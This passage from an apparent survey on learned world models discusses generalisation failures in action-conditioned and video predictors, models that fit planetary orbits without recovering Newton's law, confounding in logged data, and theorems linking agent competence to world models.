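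Nam and colleagues designed a stricter test for models that take actions as input. They trained on four standard tasks and tested on eight variants that changed the goal. They confirmed statistically that each position, angle and action in a variant was individually familiar, but many of the combinations were rare in the expert runs. They also tested predictors that received the true positions of objects instead of images, to separate errors of vision from errors about dynamics. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the planner reached its goal. Avoid-T only requires the agent to move without touching the block, while Stack-T involves contact with it.

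| Model, trained only on Push-T | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, from images | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model, from images | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| DINO-WM, from images | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| Transformer given true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

Two of the three image models failed to avoid the block, although this is easier than pushing it. The predictor that received true positions did not fail, so the image models' errors there came mostly from how they represented the scene. All four models did worse on Stack-T than on Push-T, even the one that received true positions, so new kinds of contact also cause errors about dynamics. When the agent moves freely, its new position is roughly its old position plus a displacement that depends on the action, so a model can learn the effects of position and action from separate examples. When the agent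 touches the block, the effect of a push depends on where it pushes, so a model can no longer learn the two effects separately.

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which new combinations are harmless. If each quantity in the next state depends on only a few current quantities, and the model has learned these dependencies correctly, then the log needs to cover only the values that each dependency uses, even if the overall combination is new. This kind of connection between hypotheses lets left presses provide evidence about the right button.

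Some of the error increases in this study look worse than they are because the starting errors were so small. On one cube-moving task, the error of two predictors with true positions rose about a thousandfold, but only from around 0.00005 on the training task to about 0.05. A third predictor's error was already 0.05 on the training task and fell by about 40% on the new one.

### Beyond the logged range

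Kang and colleagues tested video models on a ball rolling at constant speed, with speeds and sizes inside and outside the training range. Each model saw three frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest. After training on 3 million videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the range, which is nearly perfect because measuring speeds from video already introduces an error of 0.010. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

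Kang and colleagues conclude from other experiments that the models instead copy the most similar training example. They trained one model on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. When it received a ball at a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down after the opening frames until it moved like one from the training set. A model trained with a narrower gap between the two speed ranges got most in-between speeds right. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. The survey *World Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that newer video models capture regularities correlated with physics but do not enforce its laws.

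If missing data cause such errors, a measure of coverage should predict where they occur. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested this with a 350-million-parameter model trained on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks. They developed three signals that accurately predicted where the model's output would drift from the true dynamics. They then rewarded an agent for going where the signals were high, and as few as 50 real runs were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had never seen. This agent is a practical version of the information-seeking agents from the exploration theorems, and like them, it needs an environment it can act in.

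### The law or only the paths

A model might predict all observed paths correctly without representing the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance between them.

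The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the numbers, to find the law implied by the model's output, and got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

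The comparison somewhat favours that second predictor. A planet that is much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the paths contain little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the force formula. Some of the error may therefore come from missing data, although this alone would not explain why the law changed from sample to sample.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. They trained models on 20 million games and then fine-tuned them on many small sets of arbitrary labels, one label for each board position. A model that had learned the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a trained transformer and an untrained one both scored 0.70. When they asked models to output the board itself, the boards were often wrong but allowed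 exactly the right set of next moves, which was all the models had needed to predict the next move.

The method rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that if any function could have produced the data, no way of extrapolating is better on average than any other. The way a learner extrapolates from a few examples therefore shows which functions it favours. In Solomonoff prediction, such a preference is called a prior, and the experiment measures the prior that a network gets from its architecture and training.

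On an ordinary reference machine, "the speed stays constant" is a shorter program than the same rule with an exception for unfamiliar speeds, so M would probably extrapolate correctly where Kang's models failed. As with the simplicity defence, this depends on the machine. Because M's prior differs from that of neural networks, neither their failures nor Dreamer 4's success in the Nether is evidence for or against M. But if the orbits do not determine a planet's mass, M cannot learn it from them either, because the gap is in the data.

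### Logs with hidden reasons

A log can mislead even if it contains many examples of every action. Suppose the machine with two buttons has a pressure gauge that the operator can see but the log leaves out. At each step, the pressure is low or high with equal probability. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0.9 if the pressure is low and nothing if it is high. The operator presses right when the pressure is low and left when it is high.

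Half the presses in this log are right presses, and every one of them paid 0.9. A model that fits the log perfectly predicts 0.9 for the right button. But an agent that always presses right will meet high pressure half the time, so

$$\mathbf E[r \mid \text{right}] = 0.9, \qquad \mathbf E[r \mid do(\text{right})] = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$$

The notation do(right) means that something outside the system sets the action to right, whatever the pressure. Always pressing right is worse than always pressing left, although it looks nearly twice as good in the log.

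Statisticians call the pressure a confounder, because it influences both the action and the result. Good coverage doesn't prevent the resulting error. The policy of always pressing right has a coverage coefficient of 2, and a longer log would only make the model more certain. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call the usual methods of model learning fundamentally inconsistent in such settings. The learner can't find the problem by studying the log more closely, because the log would look the same if the right button always yielded 0.9 and the operator chose by flipping a coin. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that different processes can match on everything in a log and still differ under interventions.

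*WhatIf* (2026) proves that, under some milder conditions, predictions learned from logged data match the results of intervening if the logged action depended on nothing relevant beyond the recorded history. An agent's own history meets this requirement because the agent chooses its actions based on that history. The convergence theorems for AIXI therefore still hold. They allow an adversary to pick the actions, but not one who can see relevant information missing from the history.

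A mixture that takes actions as inputs would go badly wrong on the operator's log. Its correct hypothesis about the machine gives each payment of 0.9 a probability of one half, while the false hypothesis that the right button always pays gives it a probability of 1. After twenty right presses, the odds have shifted toward the false hypothesis by a factor of about a million. A joint predictor can do a little better, since it can also consider operators who read gauges. But a gauge reader and a coin flipper with a reliable button are hypotheses that predict the log equally well, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

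*WhatIf* lists four remedies: randomised exploration, recording the missing variable, finding proxies for it, or modelling the confounding explicitly. Without any of these, a learner can still calculate limits on what each button is worth. The operator pressed right half the time and got 0.9 from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the right button could have given anything from 0 to 1 the other half of the time, so always pressing right is worth between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, always pressing left is worth between 0.25 and 0.75. A learner that prepares for the worst case would choose the right button and get 0.45, although the left one would give 0.5.

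Hidden influences also matter for questions about a particular past event. Suppose an unrecorded current pushes a boat off course as it steers north, and we want to know where it would have gone had it steered east in the same current. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models trained on what actually happened cannot determine this on their own, whatever their data or size. They predict an average over possible currents, but the answer depends on the current that was there.

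To estimate the outcome of an action that wasn't taken, the proposed method starts with the actual outcome, adds the model's prediction for the alternative action, and subtracts its prediction for the action taken. For example, if the model predicts 5 metres north for the course a boat took and 5 metres east for another course, and the boat ended up 5 metres north and 2 metres west, the method's estimate for the other course is 3 metres east. The method works approximately, over short times, when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. On four simulators, it raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

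### What competence implies

A different line of work starts from what an agent can do and asks what it must therefore know. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many visible states, its laws do not change, and every state can be reached from every other. They prove that the agent's policy then determines each transition probability P to within

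$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates the probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose the right button gives a coin 30% of the time. Both goals require pressing it a hundred times, but one is to get at most k coins and the other is to get more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will prefer "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when it is well above, so the k at which it switches, divided by 100, estimates the probability. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

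In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly see.

The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at a set of goals, some of which require pressing the right button. It does not explain how an agent could come to know about an action it has never taken. An agent that has always pressed left and is wrong about the right button will fail at some of the goals that require it, so the agent is not general in the theorem's sense, however much reward it earns. Finding out whether an agent is general would require testing it on goals that involve the right button.

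The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also rules out traps, which are the most harmful things to be wrong about. The agent may also miss rare events. If the right button causes some fault one time in a thousand, the bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that when goals depend only on the next step, even an optimal policy gives no definite information about the transition probabilities.

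Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had earlier proved a similar theorem about changes in the environment rather than in the goal. It covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. If an agent makes the best decision after every change to the environment's variables, including random mixtures of changes, then in almost all cases its choices are enough to infer the causal relations among everything that affects its success. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they are enough to infer those relations approximately.

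In the pressure gauge example, suppose the agent cannot see the gauge but knows each button's reward at each pressure. Pressing right is better whenever the chance of low pressure is above 5/9, since 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. Now suppose someone forces the pressure low with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the agent starts to press right once q exceeds 1/9, it must believe that the chance of low pressure without intervention is 1/2, because 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/2 = 5/9.

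Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, so the theorem also limits what an agent can learn from confounded logs. The operator's log fits both the machine with the hidden gauge and the machine whose right button always pays 0.9, so a learner that has only this log must behave the same way on both. If it presses right a fraction f of the time, it loses 0.05f per step on the first machine and 0.4(1 − f) on the second, compared with always pressing the better button. Its worst-case loss is smallest when it presses right eight times in nine, which loses about 0.044 per step on either machine.
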